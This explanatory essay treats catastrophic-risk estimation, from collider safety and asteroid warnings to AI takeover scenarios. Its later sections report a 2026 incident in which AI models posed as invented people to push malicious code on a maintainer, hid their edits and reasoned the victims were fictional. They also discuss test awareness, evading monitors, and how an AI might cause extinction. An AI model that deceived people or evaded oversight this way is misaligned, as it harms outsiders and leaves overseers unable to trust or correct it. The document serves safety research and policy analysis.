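Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" such disasters. They also argued, as did Dar, De Rujula and Heinz in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. From this, Dar's group calculated that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten planned years was below one in 50 million.

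In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the limit that Dar's group had put on the risk of the collider destroying the Earth, one in 50 million, by the world's population of 6 billion. This allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit that Busza's group gave, one in 100,000, allows for 60,000. These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk could be zero. But both groups had first presented such limits as reassuring in themselves. Dar's group wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but at the limit they had calculated, it would probably destroy the Earth in that time.

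After Kent's criticism, Busza's group removed its reassurances about the limits and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, though it still regarded the theoretical arguments as sufficient. Kent mainly objected that nobody had decided in advance how small the risk had to be, which left physicists with a stake in the experiment to judge whether their own result was good enough. He argued for a limit of about one in 10^15 a year, or lower, by comparison with rules on radiation.

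The calculation also had a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had already run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion a year, so in this case fixing the mistake made the experiment look safer.

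Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the next machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. Then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted more analysis. They also praised the safety report for using three largely separate arguments, so that if one failed, the next would still offer some protection. The arguments were that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would keep an electric charge and so be detectable in nature, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain stars.

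A physicist who worked on that report once spoke of a probability below one in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)*. No human argument is reliable enough by itself to support such a figure.

The same applies to AI safety cases, probably with higher error rates. Suppose a developer calculates that a model's risk is one in a million, but there is a one-in-100 chance that it missed something serious, in which case the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000. METR has found weak reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports more than once, so a one-in-100 chance of missing something serious seems optimistic. A developer that wants to claim a smaller risk needs independent arguments more than greater precision in its calculation.

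Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* starts from much the same problem, that evidence rarely determines the probability of very unlikely outcomes. It reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that planners sometimes have good reason to round that probability down to zero. The two positions are compatible if planners round down when nobody can describe how the harm would happen, and add a margin for error when somebody can.

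### A threshold that worked

Astronomers have a numerical trigger that works. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

An observatory in Chile first reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within weeks, three centres that calculate orbits agreed that its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to cause blast damage. IAWN issued a notice on 29 January 2025, when the chance of impact was 1.3%, and the UN's space office told every member state. Global Challenges Foundation's *Near earth asteroids* describes this as the first time an asteroid had met the criteria for a notice.

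The probability peaked at 3.1%, as the UN office later reported on Gondola, and fell below 1% by 21 February. Three days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%. Impact probabilities usually rise and then fall like this. After early observations, the asteroid could still be anywhere in a long strip of space on the day of the possible impact. As astronomers shorten the strip, the Earth takes up a larger share of it and the probability rises, until the strip no longer includes the Earth and the probability falls.

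The asteroid will miss, but that doesn't make the notice a mistake. If the calculations are sound, about 76 of every 77 asteroids with a 1.3% chance will miss. The network can tolerate this because a notice takes little effort, and it reserves more demanding steps for higher probabilities. It had agreed to begin planning on the ground at 10%. Below 1%, astronomers keep watching. The thresholds follow the break-even rule, since a less demanding precaution is worthwhile at a lower probability.

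The network also set these thresholds before it had a particular asteroid to argue about, a step Kent found missing at Brookhaven. But an AI developer could not simply copy the 1% threshold. Astronomers know the laws of motion and can expect better data within weeks, whereas a developer may run another year of tests and still not know whether a novice could make a virus with its model's help.

### What numbers exist for AI?

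The best-known figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts hardly moved closer together over months of discussion.

Whether the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates matters depends on the precaution. Either estimate would justify the $20 million filter if it really removed 40% of the risk. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' estimate is about 600,000 times the filter's yearly break-even probability, and the superforecasters' is about 80,000 times. Suppose instead that a worldwide slowdown cost $100 trillion in total, somewhat less than a year of the world's output, and removed a tenth of the risk up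 to 2100. Counting only people alive today, the slowdown would break even if that risk were 1.25%, so the experts' estimate would justify it but the superforecasters' would not.

Neither group has a record good enough to settle the matter. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved this in July 2025. But the superforecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted the results of the laboratory trial better than the biologists did. Forecasters may be good at judging how slowly laboratory work changes but underestimate how fast AI does.

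The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is more useful to a developer because it estimates how much particular changes would affect the risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With stronger safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell back to about 0.4%.

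At $10 million a life, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion, so cutting the annual risk from 1.5% to 0.4% would be worth about $11 billion a year, far more than the filters would cost. That figure depends on the experts' judgement, which may be unreliable. Most of them did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the study came out.

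Modellers have more data on cyberattacks, because companies and insurers record losses from past attacks. In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

In a simple model, 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage, for an expected annual loss of $200 million. If AI doubles both the number of groups and their success rate, the expected loss rises to $800 million. A reader can dispute each of the four inputs separately, but errors in them multiply. If each input could be three times too high, the total could be 81 times too high. Records of past attacks also provide little evidence about an attack much larger than any so far.

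### Thresholds for risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that developers state how much risk they will accept, as some other industries do, and not only which capabilities would worry them. A company could compare a model's estimated risk with this *risk threshold*, or use the threshold to decide where to set its capability thresholds. They preferred the second use for now because AI risk estimates are so unreliable.

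Suppose a company will accept at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. If it expects one serious attempt every ten years, then to stay within that limit, the model must not raise an attempt's chance of success by more than one in 10,000. A laboratory trial with 153 participants could not detect so small an effect. The company would learn from this calculation that its tests cannot show whether it meets its own standard, which it would not learn from a threshold that refers only to "meaningful" help.

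At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define it by a model's capabilities instead of a probability. Companies following the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly base their risk tiers on capabilities, and risk estimates are optional. The four developers' frameworks still set no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

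### Should such numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can count similar past events, calculate from a well-tested theory, or guess. They argue that extinction by AI has no similar past events, and that no theory predicts it the way the laws of motion predict asteroid impacts. The estimates are therefore guesses, and expressing them as precise numbers makes them look more scientific than they are. People who forecast elections well have not shown that they can forecast extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a government that restricts people's freedom should have reasons that those people can examine.

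This is a strong argument against a law that takes effect when the median forecast passes, say, 1%, but a weaker one against using numbers at all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that people who manage risk often have only rough, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' opinions, and must still choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. A developer that rejects the $20 million filter for lack of reliable probabilities is acting as if the risk were below one in 20,000, but nobody can question that judgement because the developer hasn't written it down.

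Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low, such as better defences against cyberattacks. The break-even rule can identify them. If a precaution would pay for itself even at the lowest probability any informed person gives, forecasters don't need to agree on the probability. The filter in the first example fails this test, since it breaks even at one in 20,000 and the more sceptical forecasters' figures imply one in 400,000 or less. If the same filter cost $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself at any probability above one in 4 million, so even a forecaster whose figure implied one in 3 million could support it.

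## What should be done about scenarios that no test could refute?

Astronomers could rule out an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 by watching it for a few more weeks, but it is harder to say what would rule out that an AI model is planning a takeover. Suppose a model has a goal its developer never intended, and can predict that the developer would retrain it if anyone found out. It behaves well in every test, and for every customer, until it is too powerful to stop. A safe model would also behave well, so nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour before the takeover. Researchers call this pretence *deceptive alignment*, where alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend.

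### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, think that scenarios no test could refute should not guide policy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI built with anything like today's methods would have alien aims and, once it was more powerful than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask what this theory predicts about today's weaker systems, without demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof. If it predicts nothing, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable" and closer to theology than to science.

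They compare the theory to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. A poisoner would also smile and offer the cookies round, but nobody sensible believes in a plot without some specific sign of one. Similarly, millions of people use AI models every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a milder charge in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, though further research might settle it. One of their examples is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was always going to either hit Earth or miss it. The example is awkward for them because the warning network acted before anyone knew which would happen, though they do want governments to make reducing uncertainty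 a goal in itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can separate out such risks and then give them low priority.

To say that no test could refute a scenario is to claim that every observation anyone could make before the harm is about as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. Such observations give a reasonable person no grounds to raise or lower their estimate of the scenario's probability. Anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence for a scenario must therefore count good behaviour as at least some evidence against it.

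Alarming behavior can be stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than its absence is that the model is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims. A model with such aims would have a 30% chance of doing something alarming within a year, and a safe model would have a 5% chance. The person's estimate should rise to 60% if the model does something alarming that year, but fall only to about 16% if it doesn't.

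Yudkowsky and Soares do count bad behaviour as evidence, and say their theory predicts cases such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and another that regularly cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are human failings, not alien ones. Whichever side is right, a theory that gains support from these cases must lose some when models behave well.

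### The reply

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence, and they call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Their reason doesn't depend on their theory. Developers train a model until it sounds friendly, so it would sound friendly whatever was going on inside. This is a fair point, and it would apply equally to a person whose employer had dictated every word.

They also argue that developers will get only one try, because "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", meaning before an AI system has the power to kill everyone. Until then, people can study and correct the system but can't see how it would behave with that power, and afterwards a mistake is fatal.

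Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp gap. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in the position Microsoft is in, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but unable to take over the world. During that time, developers could notice and fix problems, as carmakers did.

Developers can't fix deception they don't notice, but the scenario in which a model deceives them still leads to a useful prediction. If models gain ability gradually, some should be capable enough to attempt deception but not to succeed. A long series of steadily stronger models with no failed attempts at deception would therefore count against the scenario. It would not refute it, because a weak model might hold back if it predicts that it would be caught.

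The charge also applies to optimists. The theory that AI will stay friendly as it becomes powerful predicts the same friendly chatbots as the pessimists' theory, so the chatbots are poor evidence for either. Barnett and colleagues' strongest objection is to the book's confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI would share human preferences. The evidence is too noisy to support such an extreme probability, though it can still support taking the scenario seriously.

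Narayanan and Kapoor at least made forecasts that could be proved wrong. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have refuted such predictions or soon will.

### Three kinds of scenario

People use "untestable" for scenarios that call for different responses:

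- Untestable in principle: no observation could ever count for or against the scenario. An example is a model whose hidden aim never affects its behaviour, its reasoning or anything measurable inside it.
- Testable only by the disaster: the decisive observation is the harm itself. Nobody can find out whether people would regain control from a superhuman AI without losing control first.
- Testable in parts: the whole chain has never happened, but researchers can examine some of its links separately.

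A scenario that is untestable in principle can be set aside, since an aim that never affects anything does no harm. In the takeover scenario, only the disaster itself could test the last step, but most of the earlier steps can be tested beforehand. Reactor engineers were in the same position, and they learned a great deal about meltdowns by studying valves and relays.

### A takeover in parts

For a patient model to take over, all of these claims must be true:

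| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model can often tell a test from real use | observed |
| It behaves better when it suspects a test | some signs; researchers disagree about how much |
| It deceives people although nobody told it to | observed once in the real world, to complete a set task |
| It can get past its developer's monitors | observed sometimes, when evaluators asked for it |
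| Its copies cooperate | observed on a single task |
| It has a lasting aim of its own and hides it | not observed |
| It could take control and keep it | no test exists |

Ten years ago, every row in the table was conjecture. The rows that no longer are mostly concern the model's abilities. The central claim, that the model has a lasting hidden aim, is still conjecture.

### The July 2026 incident

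The strongest evidence about deception came from an accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a routine exercise in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour.

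AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the change. In another run, a model posted public notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

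AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But some models misbehaved even with correct instructions, and nobody had asked any of them to deceive. AISI found no resulting harm and credits this largely to human vigilance, though harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

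Mythos 5 deceived without being told to, but this isn't the takeover scenario. It was trying to finish its assigned task, not to gain power for an aim of its own, and no model tried to break out of AISI's secure environment. A model patiently scheming to take over would be unlikely to have risked exposure over a training exercise.

The incident also showed that a model with good overall results in alignment testing could still attack a stranger. Before it, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 for alignment and ahead of all but one of its other earlier models, though it warned that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals.

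### Replaying the attack

In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an investigation of why Mythos 5 submitted malicious code. The researchers went back to the moment just before the submission. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of its work so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt anyone.

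After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments for this claim, all of which supported carrying on. For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning"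 and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they lack the training details needed to confirm it.

Motivated reasoning could be harder to monitor than a secret plan. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch the model writing about deceiving people, but may miss the danger if motivated reasoning has led the model to conclude that there is nobody there to deceive. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

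The team then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was, and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, the reason was mostly a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account, whereas the newer models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

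### How test awareness weakens a good result

The newer Claude models' improvement may come from better values or from a better ability to recognise tests. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Its successors did so much more often, and models that suspected a test generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether test recognition or better training explains it.

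A good result can still be evidence that a model is safe, but its strength depends on how often misaligned models recognise the test and behave. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, safe models always pass the test, and misaligned models that don't recognise it fail 60% of the time. If misaligned models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 9%. If they recognise it half the time and then behave, a pass lowers it to 15%. If they always recognise it and behave, the chance stays at 20%.

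In the middle case, five independent passes would lower the chance to about 4%, so varied tests are more useful than repeated ones. Evaluators also need to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. AISI searches the model's reasoning for signs of this and asks the model afterwards what the exercise was for. When asked, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than its reasoning had suggested.

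A simulation could also exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its victims are fictional may attack when it otherwise wouldn't. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. But in July, Mythos 5 called real people "personas" and attacked them, and OpenAI has found its models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. A model's belief that nothing is real is therefore a poor excuse for what it does, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour even when a model holds that belief.

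### Evidence against the scenario

Researchers have also looked for signs of hidden aims and not found them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no case of it. Test awareness weakens this result, as just described, but the result is still some evidence against hidden aims.

Records of what models did outside alignment tests are harder to explain away. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from training and testing, which the company ran after incidents involving its own models. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and nothing else as serious.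 In all four, Claude had broken into real systems after being told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

The search was for break-ins, so it would not have found quiet sabotage of a research project. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts had also left out the set that contained the fourth incident. Still, a model with a strong drive to escape would have had a great many opportunities, and the search found no attempt to escape.

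The scenario is also less plausible for now because models reason in text that people can read, which makes it harder for them to conspire in secret. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack because Mythos 5 wrote out its plans, including how to disguise the malicious code. But nobody knows how long developers will be able to read such plans, or whether what a model writes always reflects what drives its behaviour.

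### Could an AI kill everyone?

Researchers can check part of the scenario's last step without any AI, even though the step looks impossible to test. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that no scenario they could describe would conclusively threaten extinction, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by three routes.

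The nuclear war scenario did not refute the hypothesis. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and cold. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs.

Engineered diseases were stronger evidence against it. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to reach some other way.

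Geoengineering could also make the whole planet uninhabitable. Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases could be enough, if an AI could have them made without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer says none of this could happen by accident. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the necessary weapons or factories, win people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Researchers can examine each of these further claims. The study assesses whether extinction is feasible, not how likely it is, and extinction would be very hard to bring about. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that an AI with enough access and authority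 could still cause great devastation without causing extinction.

### What would change people's minds

Another way to find out whether a scenario is testable is to ask people who disagree about it what evidence would change their minds. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

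*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how sceptics and people more concerned about AI risk worked together to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't.

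On average, the groups expected the answer to one of the top questions to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. An unlikely answer could cause a much larger change, but nobody expected the next few years to settle much. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. So the sceptics did not find the scenario absurd, and much of the dispute was about timing. It was also about the burden of proof, according to Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of a Vox article. Someone who thinks a powerful new technology is dangerous until shown to be safe will read the same test results differently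 from someone who thinks it is safe until shown to be dangerous.

The study had only 22 participants, too few to show what experts in general think. It also took place before models had deceived anyone outside a test, so the participants might answer differently today.

### Is a bare possibility enough?

The *precautionary principle* is an attempt to settle who bears the burden of proof. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version does not specify how much evidence is needed before the principle applies.

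In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson showed the problem with requiring no evidence for a catastrophic scenario before acting on it. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution, then the possibility that the precaution will cause a catastrophe justifies not taking it, and we have no basis for choosing between the two. For example, cutting carbon emissions might prevent a climate disaster, but it is also possible that the cuts would wreck the economy and lead to nuclear war. Similarly, halting all AI development might prevent an AI takeover, or it might leave the world without the one system that could have stopped a pandemic.

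In 2006, Stephen Gardiner proposed solving this problem by limiting a strict form of precaution, in which people choose the option with the least bad worst case. He would apply it only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic, which excludes Manson's more fanciful chains of events.

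Most people would accept that probability estimates for AI takeover are unreliable and that the worst case is unacceptable. How much they would give up depends on the precaution. A developer that monitors its models loses some money and speed, but a world that stopped building AI might lose new medicines. Gardiner's conditions therefore support monitoring much more clearly than stopping AI development, even for someone who finds the threat realistic.

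Gardiner gives no detailed test of "realistic". Gregor Betz, another philosopher, comes closer by sorting possibilities according to what people have shown about them. A possibility is *verified* if someone has shown that it is consistent with everything known, and *refuted* if someone has shown that it isn't. It is *merely articulated* if someone has described it but nobody has verified or refuted it. Betz argues that planners should not treat merely articulated possibilities as impossible just because they are unproven, or as established just because they are unrefuted.

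RAND's calculations come close to refuting the scenario in which an AI kills everyone by launching the world's nuclear weapons, at least for today's arsenals and given the current understanding of nuclear winter. Planners could drop the claim of extinction and still have strong reasons to prevent a nuclear war.

The patient takeover has been described but not shown to be possible. Some of its parts have happened, so they are possible separately, but that doesn't show they are possible together. A person can be in London at noon or in Tokyo at noon, but not both on the same day. Models that deceive people have so far done it in reasoning that investigators could read, and nobody has shown whether a model trained by today's methods could keep one secret aim through years of training and testing.

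Betz sorts scenarios by what is currently known about them, so a scenario can change groups. The scenario in which an agent deceives strangers to finish its task was merely articulated for years, but it has been verified since July 2026.

### What a developer can do anyway

An *if-then commitment* lets people act on a scenario without agreeing how likely it is. A developer promises to adopt a specific safeguard if a model shows a specific warning sign, as with a capability threshold. A sceptic who expects the sign never to appear can accept this because they don't expect to need the safeguard.

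A patient model would avoid giving the sign. Developers can partly address this by choosing signs of ability instead of intention. For example, a company could promise not to give a model unsupervised access to the training of its successors if the model can evade its monitors when evaluators ask it to. Astra could sometimes do this, so the condition is realistic. A company can also treat the loss of a reliable test as a sign, much as Meta tracks the failure of its controls. But a model might deliberately fail an ability test as well, and companies have rewritten such promises when they became inconvenient.

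Other measures are worth taking because they help in many scenarios. After July, AISI began to restrict internet access during its tests and to monitor them as they run. Both measures help against a scheming model, an overeager one or a human intruder, so AISI did not have to decide which threat was real. Similarly, the careful maintainer who refused the malicious code would have refused it from a person too.

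The same approach works outside AI companies. RAND has studied three imaginary pathogens, one that spreads fast, one that spreads before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists in the environment and also attacks animals and plants. It looked at respirators, air cleaning and detection systems that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. This equipment would be useful whether an outbreak came from nature, a terrorist or an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such resilience, and argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things worse. But respirators and code review offer little protection in the most extreme scenario, where the opponent is far more capable than everyone defending against it.

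The third option is research that makes parts of a scenario testable before the disaster happens. AISI points out that evaluations of what a model *will* do are harder to design than evaluations of what it *can* do, but there are new methods. In one, AISI gives a model a record in which the model appears to have already begun sabotaging a safety project, and watches whether it continues. Because the model doesn't have to start the sabotage, evaluators can study behavior that may otherwise be too rare to observe.

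Researchers can also change one fact at a time, as in the replays of the July attack. Anthropic uses such comparisons to distinguish a model that misses the harm from one that recognises it and goes ahead, because the two need different safeguards. A developer could also secretly train a model to have a hidden aim, then see whether its own auditors find it. If they don't, their clean reports on other models are weaker evidence than they thought that those models have no hidden aims.

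All of this research is on models too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it can never prove a much stronger model safe, and they may be right. But it can show that a safeguard already fails and test the intermediate claims on which the two sides disagree. Each side could help by writing down, before the next generation of models arrives, what it expects the tests to find and which results would count against its view.

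## Who decides where the line is drawn?

People can read the same test results and disagree about whether a scenario is a serious threat, so the response depends on who has the authority to decide. One or two executives have that authority at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, while Google does not name who decides. Laws in Europe and the United States now limit the companies' choices a little, and since October 2026 outside evaluators have begun working inside two of the companies.

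### Who signs off inside the companies

| Developer | Who prepares the decision | Who makes it | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | a committee can review it, and the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | in-house experts | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | learns of it afterwards, but must approve some decisions |
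| Meta | research, product and review teams | the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | general oversight |
| Google | not stated | an "appropriate governance function" | not stated |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has its greatest influence on screening, because it approves the threat models. It only advises on releases. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate, and the chief executive or a deputy then decides. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. That person can also act without consulting the group, which OpenAI states has no power to "filibuster".

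At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer send each Risk Report they approve to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Extra approval makes sense here because a company under pressure will be tempted to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. However, Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the case depends heavily on that argument. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval (Anthropic, 2026).

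Meta's Chief AI Officer, who also leads the company's AI development, supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. Under the complaints procedure Meta is developing, employees' reports of rule-breaking ultimately go to both of them and to an internal governance team. The two could therefore receive complaints about their own decisions. Anthropic's staff can take a complaint to someone who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about that officer can go to a board member.

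Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but does not list them. A member of GovAI objects in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that outsiders can't tell who could block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### The conflict of interest

The executives who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release are also responsible for the company's revenue. This can lead to bad decisions even if they are honest and estimate every probability correctly, because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

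Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would do $5 trillion of damage. By the break-even rule, society should want the precaution if the probability of the catastrophe is above one in 2,500. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than $500 billion, so its shareholders gain from the precaution only if the probability is above one in 250. If the probability is between those two figures, a company that considers only its own losses will skip a precaution that society should want.

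Anthropic gives the most direct answer. It says third parties should ultimately determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, probably through internationally coordinated regulation. Until then, it relies partly on outside reviewers. Reviewing organisations must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers must not have family or romantic ties to its staff or live with them. But reviewers have 30 days to comment after they receive a report, and Anthropic may already have made its decision by then.

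OpenAI cites its board committee, its published reasoning and the option of consulting independent experts as checks on its chief executive, who makes the decision. These checks make a bad decision easier to notice and embarrassing to defend, but the chief executive can still make one.

### What the law requires

Williams and Freund note that company frameworks became a foundation for the first laws on the subject. This may explain why those laws leave developers so much discretion.

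The European Union's AI Act covers "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
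- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

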